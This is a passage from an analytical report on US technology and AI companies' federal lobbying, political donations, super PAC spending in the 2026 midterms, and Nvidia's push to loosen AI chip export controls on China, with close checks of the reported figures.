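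The keyword search also picks up more clients as AI spreads. Keenan Austin Reed, chief executive of the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now". Some of the figure's growth could therefore come from lobbyists mentioning AI in reports on work they were already doing.

Bloomberg Government's later figures don't fit its earlier ones. In March 2026, it reported that outside firms had earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025. In June, Oprysko reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the supposed fourth-quarter record. Bloomberg Government must have changed its method or revised its data, so the jump from $37.2 million to $53 million is not reliable evidence of a surge.

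### Whether 2025 was a record

Several companies set records of their own. Meta spent more than it had in any year since it first hired federal lobbyists in 2009, and more than any other company in any industry. Apple ($10 million), Nvidia and OpenAI also had their highest annual totals. But Microsoft, ByteDance, Oracle, Qualcomm and Intel all spent less than in 2024.

Records for the whole group are less impressive because people who total technology lobbying tend to add companies each year. Axios reported that the industry spent $85.6 million in 2024, up from $68 million in 2023, which would be a 26 percent rise. The 2024 total matches the sum for nine companies in the article, but the 2023 total matches the sum for only five of them. Spending by the same nine companies rose from about $78.5 million to $85.6 million, or 9 percent.

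Issue One's list has also grown, from six companies for 2024 to eight for 2025, with the addition of Nvidia and OpenAI. Minkin put the six companies' combined spending in 2024 at $61.5 million. The total for the eight companies in 2025 was 15 percent higher, but the original six spent about $63 million that year, an increase of less than 3 percent, roughly the rate of inflation.

Even if Bloomberg compared the same companies in both years, most of the growth came from Nvidia and OpenAI. The six companies with known sums for both years spent 13 percent more in 2025, and these two account for nearly two-thirds of that increase. Spending by the other four, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, grew by about 5 percent. Some of Nvidia's increase may be costs that it didn't previously have to report.

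The five biggest companies, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, spent almost $50 million in 2017, which VICE also called a record. According to Axios' figures, the same five spent about $68 million in 2023 and $71 million in 2024. In 2025, they spent about $77 million. Consumer prices rose by a little under a third between 2017 and 2025, so the 2017 total equals roughly $65 million in 2025 dollars. After inflation, the five companies' spending therefore grew by about 17 percent over eight years. These figures leave out 2018 to 2022, so spending may have peaked earlier in real terms, especially as prices rose quickly from 2021.

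Total federal lobbying spending also set a record in 2025, passing $5 billion for the first time. It rose 14 percent from the year before, or 11 percent after inflation. Bloomberg Government puts the total at about $5.3 billion. The $109 million is around 2 percent of either figure. Spending by the six technology companies rose 13 percent, about as much as the total, which suggests that their share of federal lobbying hardly changed.

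Total lobbying had been rising since 2016, as Braseth of OpenSecrets wrote in the group's newsletter, so a record year is normal. The 2025 increase was still unusually large, and tariffs probably explain much of it. Bloomberg Government found that filings on domestic and foreign trade rose by 42 percent and filings on taxes by 20 percent. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* argues that arbitrary federal policy forces every company to pay attention to Washington, to avoid tariffs, get subsidies or change regulations. Apple imports most of what it sells, so it had the same reasons as any manufacturer to lobby more that year.

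Single organizations outside the industry also spend on this scale. The US Chamber of Commerce reported $71.2 million in lobbying in 2025, about as much as the eight technology companies in Issue One's count combined.

### Spending in 2026

Since the $109 million report, lobbying spending has risen steadily at the newer AI companies but not at the established ones. The table gives spending by quarter in millions of dollars, mostly from Axios' reviews of the filings, including *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

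| Company | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any Big Tech company. Meta had spent almost the same amount a year earlier. Its spending over the first nine months of the year fell from $19.8 million in 2025 to about $19 million in 2026.

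Seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Tesla, spent a combined $21.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly the same as in the first. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) compares this with $19.68 million for the eight largest defense contractors, which had cut their spending by 3.3 percent. Nvidia's spending was also steady, at $1.25 million.

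Issue One found faster growth using a different list of companies. The 11 companies on its list and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than the same organizations spent a year earlier. This comparison is sounder than one based on the group's annual totals because the list is the same for both periods. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter and 324 in the second. Alphabet went from 88 to 111, so the other five must have had slightly fewer between them.

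Anthropic's increase is evidence against treating spending as a sign of influence. The company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, while its relations with the government were getting worse. During its dispute with the Pentagon in the first quarter, it lobbied on defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the main subjects of that dispute. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and Anthropic's spending that quarter was its highest yet. High spending can precede favorable decisions, but it can also be a response to unfavorable ones, because a company in trouble with the government has good reason to hire more lobbyists.

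Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, but reports of their combined spending differ. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put it at about $7.5 million. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 ore, put it at nearly $6 million.

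The higher figure looks doubtful. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said the $7.5 million was 22 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, but the three companies' reports add up to $4.42 million. POGO's comparison with the third quarter of 2025 implies about $4.7 million, while the companies reported about $3.8 million.

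Double counting would explain why the gap recurs. Anthropic and OpenAI together paid outside firms $820,000 for AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had hired six new firms since late 2025. Nvidia also uses outside firms. If POGO added these firms' reports to the companies' own, its totals would be too high by roughly the size of the gap. Separate filings by affiliates, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, could account for some of the difference. Until somebody reconciles the two figures filing by filing, nearly $6 million is the better estimate because it is more consistent with what the companies reported in earlier quarters.

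## Donations, executive access and hiring outside the lobbying totals

Much of the money that technology companies and their executives put into politics doesn't count as lobbying. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. That was more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying that year. The $109 million total excludes this money, along with gifts to Trump's building projects, payments to settle his lawsuits, and spending on the 2026 elections.

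### Who paid what, and under which rules

The table lists the main payments. The figures for Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation of AI, come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the other figures come from Public Citizen, which used federal filings and news reports.

| Channel | Who paid | Date | Legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
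| Trump's inauguration | $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and from Sam Altman and Tim Cook personally | Around January 2025 | Donation to an inaugural committee |
| Trump's lawsuit against Meta | $25 million from Meta, of which $22 million is for his presidential library | January 2025 | Legal settlement |
| Trump's lawsuit against X | $10 million from X | February 2025 | Legal settlement |
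| Trump's lawsuit against YouTube | $22 million from Google for the White House ballroom | September 2025 | Legal settlement |
| White House ballroom | Undisclosed sums from Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | 2025 | Donation to a nonprofit |
| Documentary about Melania Trump | $40 million license fee from Amazon | January 2025 | Commercial contract |
| MAGA Inc. | $25 million from the Brockmans; $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded | 2025 | Super PAC donation |
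| Leading the Future | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; $25 million from the Brockmans | 2025 and 2026 | Super PAC donation |
| State elections | $65 million from Meta | For the 2026 elections | State political committees |

An inaugural committee can accept donations of any size but must disclose its donors, and companies with registered lobbyists also list these gifts on form LD-203. Technology companies and executives gave $35 million, or about 15 percent, of the record $239 million that Trump's committee raised. Anthropic gave $50,000, according to Claypool.

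Trump had sued Meta, X and YouTube for suspending his accounts after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Because a settlement payment ends a lawsuit, it isn't legally a gift or a campaign donation. But the companies were paying a plaintiff who also ran the government that regulated them, and they may have cared more about pleasing him than about the risk of losing in court.

The ballroom donations are harder to assess because they go through a nonprofit that doesn't have to publish the amounts. Amazon's film deal is a commercial purchase, though an unusually generous one. Disney made the next-highest offer, $14 million, and Melania Trump was reportedly due to receive more than 70 percent of Amazon's fee.

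Investment pledges differ from all of these because a company that promises to build data centers spends the money on its own business, so adding pledges to donations would produce a meaningless total. Apple promised $600 billion, and Public Citizen says that most of an earlier $500 billion pledge was regular operating costs. The pledges pleased Trump. At a White House dinner in September 2025, he asked Mark Zuckerberg how much Meta would invest. Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028, and a microphone later caught him telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with."

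### Company money and personal money

The largest political donations came from individuals. The Brockmans gave $50 million of their own money to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future combined. Public Citizen lists their MAGA Inc. gift under "OpenAI and executives", a category that doesn't separate company donations from personal ones. Brockman's wealth is closely connected to OpenAI's prospects, but the donation doesn't show that the company decided to make it.

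Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, but they can run employee-funded political committees, which have low contribution limits. Google's committee gave campaigns $893,000 for the 2026 elections, Amazon's $859,000 and Microsoft's $587,000, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*. Companies can also give unlimited sums to super PACs, as Tools for Humanity did.

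Meta's $65 million is company money. Public Citizen says it funds a super PAC for state races in California, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee also spent more than $1.2 million at the state level in Texas. Federal election tallies omit this state-level spending.

A donation to MAGA Inc. comes closest to a political gift to Trump himself. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) quotes him as saying of its funds, "This is my money that I control," and points out that the law prohibits such direct control. Crosby and Sims argue that the group has repeatedly received large donations from people and companies that wanted favorable treatment or had recently received it. Its biggest donors were Foris Dax, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, and the casino heiress Miriam Adelson, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds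 MAGA INC.?*. AI executives were not its main backers, and the Brockmans' gift was less than 6 percent of the $449.4 million it had raised by mid-October 2026.

### What Public Citizen's totals include

Public Citizen estimates that "Big Tech" spent at least $653 million to win favor with Trump and Republicans. Its tables break down as follows.

| Component | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk and his companies, 2024 elections | 291 |
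| Other donors, 2024 elections | 121 |
| Musk and his companies, 2026 elections | 70 |
| Other donors, 2026 elections | 64 |
| Inauguration | 35 |
| Google and Meta settlements | 44 |
| Amazon's payment to Melania Trump | 28 |
| Microsoft's sponsorship of a US venue at the Davos forum | 1 |

These add up to $654 million, because the group left a $1 million donation out of one subtotal. Musk accounts for $361 million, or 55 percent. Jeffrey and Janine Yass account for another $116 million. The group includes them because Jeffrey Yass invested in ByteDance.

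About 63 percent of the total, $412 million, went to the 2024 elections. That money could still have influenced what Trump did in office. But the election spending is poor evidence that donations caused his reversals in 2025, because he already had the industry's support when he restricted Nvidia's sales to China that April.

Excluding Musk's election spending and the 2024 elections reduces the $653 million total to $172 million. Also excluding the inauguration, the settlements and the film leaves about $65 million, considerably less than the $109 million spent on lobbying. The $65 million is a minimum because it includes none of the undisclosed ballroom gifts. The $653 million total also omits X's $10 million settlement.

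Claypool's earlier report for the same group puts the industry's "influence spending" at more than $1.1 billion, made up of $764.5 million in political spending, $314 million in lobbying, and $48.6 million for the inauguration and ballroom. Musk gave $351 million of the total. At least $391 million appears to predate 2025, based on the group's later figures for what Musk and the Yasses spent on the 2024 elections.

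The larger figure is a poor measure of what the industry spent to win over Trump. It includes about $103 million from donors who favored Democrats, such as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and some money that donors had only pledged. Its lobbying component overlaps with Bloomberg's total, so the two can't be added together. Claypool also counts Google's settlement as a ballroom donation and puts inauguration gifts at $21.6 million, while the later report puts them at $35 million.

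### Access to the president

Executives used the September 2025 dinner mainly to praise Trump in public. Altman called him "a pro-business, pro-innovation President", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thanked him for the administration's role in reducing the penalties it sought in an antitrust case against Google. The remarks show that the executives wanted the president's goodwill, but they do not show what the executives asked him for in private.

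Donations helped secure some of this access. Altman and Jensen Huang each attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, in 2025. Altman also met Trump at the president's New Jersey golf club that summer. Huang went to the state dinner for Trump in Britain and a White House dinner for Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and he says Trump answers his texts at any hour.

Trump also used his access to the executives to make demands. When he learned that Amazon planned to show customers how much tariffs added to prices, he made an angry call to its founder, Jeff Bezos. Amazon apparently dropped the plan, and Trump told reporters that Bezos had "solved the problem very quickly". Trump put this pressure on Amazon even though it had already given to the inauguration and bought the film.

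David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, had a more formal role as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He had given $400,000 to pro-Trump super PACs in the 2024 campaign and hosted a fundraiser that brought in $12 million. Trump appointed him as a "special government employee", a category for temporary staff who may keep their outside jobs. Conflict-of-interest law still applies to them, but the government can grant waivers. Sacks kept hundreds of AI-related investments, according to Public Citizen.

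Sacks could affect policy directly. His podcast sponsored the summit where the White House released its AI plan in July 2025, and Claypool noted that a draft of the December 2025 executive order gave him a central role in choosing which state laws to challenge. He had a conflict of interest, but he might have given the same advice without the investments, since he had publicly backed Trump and opposed regulation. He still had access to Trump after leaving the post in March 2026, as his call to Trump in May showed.

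That March, Trump named Zuckerberg, Huang, Andreessen and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Public Citizen counted nine technology billionaires and only one scientist among the appointees. The council can only advise, but membership gives executives another route to officials. Lobbying reports don't cover it because the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts what people say as members of a federal advisory committee. The appointments can't have caused the main decisions of 2025, which came earlier.

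### Hiring people close to Trump

Meta gave senior roles to several people with ties to Trump or his party. It named Dina Powell McCormick, an adviser in Trump's first term, president and vice chair, and Trump praised the choice on social media. It added Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship and a friend of Trump, to its board, and promoted Joel Kaplan, a Republican lawyer, to its top policy job. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as army secretary, according to a Fortune headline from November 2026.

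People also moved from the industry into government. Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the AI data company Scale AI, now leads the White House science office. Gail Slater, who once lobbied for internet companies, led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department for little more than a year. Some observers saw her as a strong opponent of technology monopolies, so an industry background didn't reliably make an official friendly to the industry.

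Companies that wanted a connection to Trump could also hire a lobbying firm. Brian Ballard, the founder of Ballard Partners, has close ties to the administration. Bloomberg Government found from the firm's lobbying reports that it took in more than $88 million in 2025, over 350 percent more than in 2024. That made it the highest-earning lobbying firm in Washington, ahead of Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck ($73.9 million) and BGR ($71.5 million). Checkmate Government Relations, run by a friend of Donald Trump Jr., earned $21.4 million in its first year with a Washington office.

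Unlike donations, these fees count as lobbying. Ballard's clients range from Netflix to Harvard, and many lobbying firms were busiest with trade and tariffs. Ballard's growth shows that people would pay heavily for access to the Trump administration, but it is weak evidence about AI companies in particular.

### Money for stronger AI rules

Some AI money goes to groups that favor stronger safeguards over deregulation. One is Public First, a rival network to Leading the Future that gets much of its funding from Anthropic and its staff. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. A gift for other work can still free up money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million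 to the network.

Other groups have weaker ties to the AI companies' leaders. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together from Democratic donors. Both campaign against candidates they associate with the industry.

Tallies differ on which side spent more because they include different groups. PaidForPolitics counts $36.0 million from Leading the Future's network, on the industry side, and $26.8 million from the network of Public First, which wants stronger rules. Gage, using a tracker by the publication Transformer, reports $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for all groups that want stronger rules.

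Gage's industry figure is probably too low. It equals the amount that PaidForPolitics says Leading the Future's network spent supporting candidates, which excludes $8.2 million the network spent opposing one candidate. Adding that $8.2 million would raise Gage's combined total to $80.5 million, close to the $79 million that Sataua reports from another tracker, Tech Influence Watch. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much higher total because it includes the cryptocurrency industry.

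### What the election spending achieved

Both sides did poorly for much of 2026. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). The table shows the results of some later races that attracted AI money.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
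|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15.0 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
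| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's biggest success looks like the defeat of Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the network helped keep out an opponent without getting a candidate who clearly shared its views.

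After that primary, the money moved mainly to safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. PaidForPolitics calculates that 69 percent of Leading the Future's general-election money in decided races backed the winner, but such win rates are misleading because much of the money went to people who would have won anyway. By Gage's account, the network lost all three of the competitive November races it chose, and its wins, except for Moskowitz's seat, came in safe seats.

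The effect of AI money can't be isolated from the midterm results because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The Democrats Public First backed generally won, while its Republicans mostly lost. All 11 candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, but most were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the national swing. Voters more directly opposed one of the industry's priorities by siding against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

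MAGA Inc. did even worse. It spent $30.1 million attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who won. PaidForPolitics found that only 1 percent of MAGA Inc.'s direct general-election spending in decided races backed the winner. That figure is based on about $41 million of spending, whereas MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) gives total spending of $471.2 million for the year through November 23. The group had $3.5 million left.

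A super PAC can also influence lawmakers who fear it will spend against them, even if it doesn't win elections. Sledge traces this approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, so members of Congress had reason to take it seriously that fall. Trump can't run for president again, so the threat of spending is a more plausible influence on Congress than on his executive orders.

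It has probably weakened since. Stan reported that Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million and says it will be active again in 2028.

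## Nvidia and the rules on selling AI chips to China

Nvidia's most valuable request in 2025 was to sell more AI chips to China. This had little to do with elections, since the president could allow the sales through the Commerce Department without a vote in Congress. The timing of Nvidia's reported lobbying spending doesn't closely match Trump's decisions when the two are compared by quarter. Critics often cite the company as evidence that lobbying works because its spending soared in the same year that he twice eased the limits on its sales.

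### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need an export license. For AI chips, it relies heavily on a score called total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip does per second with how precise they are. A chip that scores above a set level needs a license for export to China. BIS also sets a policy for reviewing applications. It will almost certainly refuse an application under a "presumption of denial", but an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case" review.

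BIS has expanded these controls unevenly since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. One of these, the H20, has less than a sixth of the H200's total processing performance, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained AI models.

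When the government restricted the H20 too, Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of products in one quarter and expected to miss another $8 billion of sales in the next, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months To Lobby*. Together, these sums are about 2,000 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025, so even a slim chance of changing the policy would have justified the expense.

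### Would sales make China dependent?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Developers write software for the chips they have, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money, so Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them. If they can't get Nvidia's chips, their money goes to Chinese chipmakers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang has said restrictions could help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, build a protected market.

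Opponents of the sales say that China lacks the chips it needs for advanced AI. Training and running advanced AI takes enormous computing power, and the Chinese military can end up using chips sold to a Chinese company. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's top Democrat, said she had not met a single American in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, described AI as a race that the country must not lose.

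Much of the disagreement is over how soon China could make enough good chips of its own. If it could do so within a year or two, refusing to sell would cost Nvidia revenue and gain the United States little time. If it would take much longer, every H200 sold would give China computing power that it could otherwise get only by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

Chinese dependence on American chips also benefits the United States only if China accepts it. In 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests they took the risk of dependence seriously, as Huang's argument assumes. It also means that American permission to sell chips might not be enough to make China dependent on them.

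### What the government decided, and when

The main decisions came within a year of each other:

- **January 2025.** In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. Only 18 countries could have bought Nvidia's best chips without limits.
- **April 2025.** The Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China.
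- **May 2025.** BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which industry and allied governments had protested against. The rule stayed on the books, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were left unsure which parts of it still applied.
- **July 2025.** Nvidia said on July 14 that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes this as a quiet reversal.
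- **August 2025.** Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down.
- **December 2025.** On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the government.
- **January 2026.** BIS published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review, provided that applicants met additional national security requirements. Trump also put a 25 percent tariff on such chips, which the government could collect when they passed through the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxing exports directly.

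Trump's July and December decisions loosened the export controls but did not end them. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* nevertheless says that he "lifted" the ban in December, and Becher's headline says the same of the July decision. Nvidia still needed a license for every H200 sale, and by July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved only around ten Chinese companies as buyers. Trump had moved the limit up by one generation of chips, and the more advanced Blackwell chips remained "strictly banned from direct export", as Quaggin (2026) wrote in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

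Even so, the H200 decision was a substantial concession, because a year earlier the government had not allowed sales of any chip nearly as powerful. Nvidia also got what it wanted on the diffusion rule, which it had cited by document number (00636) in its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2025.

### Nvidia's spending by quarter

The table shows Nvidia's reported lobbying alongside these decisions and some of Huang's meetings and trips with Trump. The figure for the first quarter of 2025, about $990,000, is the company's annual total minus its spending in the other three quarters.

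| Quarter | Nvidia's lobbying | Huang and Trump | Main decisions on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | About $990,000 | White House meeting (January) | Biden administration issues diffusion rule |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | Mar-a-Lago dinner (April); Saudi Arabia trip (May) | H20 restriction; decision not to enforce diffusion rule |
| Q3 2025 | $1.9 million | White House meeting (July); state dinner in Britain (September) | H20 reversal; 15 percent share |
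| Q4 2025 | $1.44 million | White House dinner (November) and meeting (December) | H200 permission; 25 percent share |
| Q1 2026 | $1.29 million | Trump names Huang to his science council (March) | Rule on H200 licenses |
| Q2 2026 | $1.25 million | Beijing trip (May) | More H200 licenses |

The timing of Nvidia's lobbying spending does not suggest that it drove the decisions. Nvidia spent nearly $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, and the government then restricted H20 sales to China. The company cut its spending by more than a third in the second quarter, and the government reversed the restriction two weeks after that quarter ended. Axios reported that spending then tripled in the third quarter, but only the first two weeks of that quarter came before the July reversal. Spending fell again in the fourth quarter, when Trump approved H200 sales to China.

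This makes it unlikely that the third-quarter surge in spending caused the July reversal, but it doesn't rule out an effect from lobbying in general. Nvidia's lobbyists may have persuaded officials in the spring on a smaller budget, and the extra money from July onward may have helped with the H200. It's impossible to tell from a quarterly figure whether Nvidia spent the money in early July or late September, and Huang's meetings with the president may add little to the totals.

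Nvidia probably reported no lobbying by its own employees in 2024, which would explain part of the sevenfold rise from 2024 to 2025. According to Zafar, the company paid two outside lobbying firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024. Four quarters at that rate come to $640,000, exactly the total Nvidia reported for the year.

The favorable decisions fit Huang's meetings with Trump better than they fit Nvidia's lobbying spending. Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, 2025, four days before Nvidia announced the reversal, and again on December 3, five days before Trump approved H200 sales to China. Trump's account of haggling over the 15 percent share is even stronger evidence for the dealmaking explanation, because Trump was one of the two people involved and he described Huang changing the terms.

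The Mar-a-Lago dinner that Public Citizen cites took place in early April, and within days the government told Nvidia about the H20 restriction. NPR had reported after the dinner that the administration was dropping its plan for the restriction, so Huang may have thought he had succeeded. Huang saw Trump so often that almost any decision on chips would have come soon after one of their meetings.

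### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia's third-quarter spending may have had more to do with Congress. That year, senators added the GAIN AI Act to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The measure would have required US chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia argued that it could already supply its American customers and that the bill would restrict competition for no reason. Congress left the measure out of the final defense bill in December 2025.

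The sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, blamed Nvidia. At the December 2026 hearing, he told Huang that the company had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists" to fight his bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The $5 million matches Nvidia's total federal lobbying spending in 2025, which also covered energy, quantum computing and research funding, so only part of it went to fighting the bill.

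Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act probably did matter. The company had a clear goal and its side won, and removing one provision from a long bill is easier than persuading a president to reverse himself. But the act was also opposed by the White House, to which Republican leaders in Congress had reason to defer. Microsoft publicly supported the act, and Amazon reportedly supported it in private, since both buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Together they spent $27.25 million on lobbying in 2025, more than five times as much as Nvidia, so total spending doesn't explain the outcome.

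Trump's decisions also covered AMD's comparable chips, which is further evidence against the idea that Nvidia bought a private favor. AMD spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, considerably more than Nvidia, and $1.5 million in the third. The benefit to both companies fits the agenda explanation, but AMD was lobbying too, and it would have been hard to deny a direct competitor a policy written for Nvidia.

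### Trade talks, rare earths and David Sacks

The negotiations with China are the strongest alternative to Nvidia's lobbying as an explanation for the July reversal. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in the magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. It restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. In June, the two governments agreed to ease some of their restrictions on each other. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had included the H20 in the deal over magnets.

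The December decision also followed a truce between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, who met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended some of its newest rare earth controls. When Trump announced the H200 permission, he said he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively. The issue came up again when the two met in September 2026, and Senate Democrats used the occasion to press Trump on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

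But if China cooperated partly in exchange for access to the chips, it is odd that Chinese officials told companies not to buy them. They may have wanted the restrictions lifted on principle, or wanted the option of buying later. US officials also had an incentive to present a decision that many Republicans disliked as the result of hard bargaining.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had his own reasons to favor chip sales to China. He opposed the diffusion rule, and in 2025 he made almost the same argument as Huang, that shutting Nvidia out of China would hand the market to Huawei. He also held AI investments. According to the New York Times article in Khaleej Times, Sacks and other industry insiders in the administration helped Huang get access to the president. So Sacks's views and Nvidia's lobbying weren't entirely separate causes. Huang would have had a harder time reaching Trump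 without a sympathetic adviser, and Sacks could bring in the head of the country's most valuable company to support his position.

The administration also stood to make money from the revenue shares. It denies ever changing course. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton said in December 2026 that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American companies (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That fairly describes its policy on Blackwell chips, but it doesn't explain why the administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it in July.

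Nvidia's access and arguments probably helped, especially by making Trump receptive to sales that he might otherwise have kept as a bargaining tool. The trade talks better explain the timing of the H20 reversal. The H200 decision is harder to attribute to either Nvidia or the talks, because it came shortly after both Huang's meeting and the truce with Xi.

### Many licenses, few sales

The H200 permission was worth much less to Nvidia than the announcement suggested. The best evidence comes from license records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November 2026. BIS normally keeps this information confidential, but Mast used a power under the Export Control Reform Act that lets Congress disclose it. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman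 Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868, across 21 applications as of May 11, 2026. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X and included:

- 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries
- 75,000 for Alibaba
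- 43,000 for Baidu
- 4,000 for the carmaker BYD

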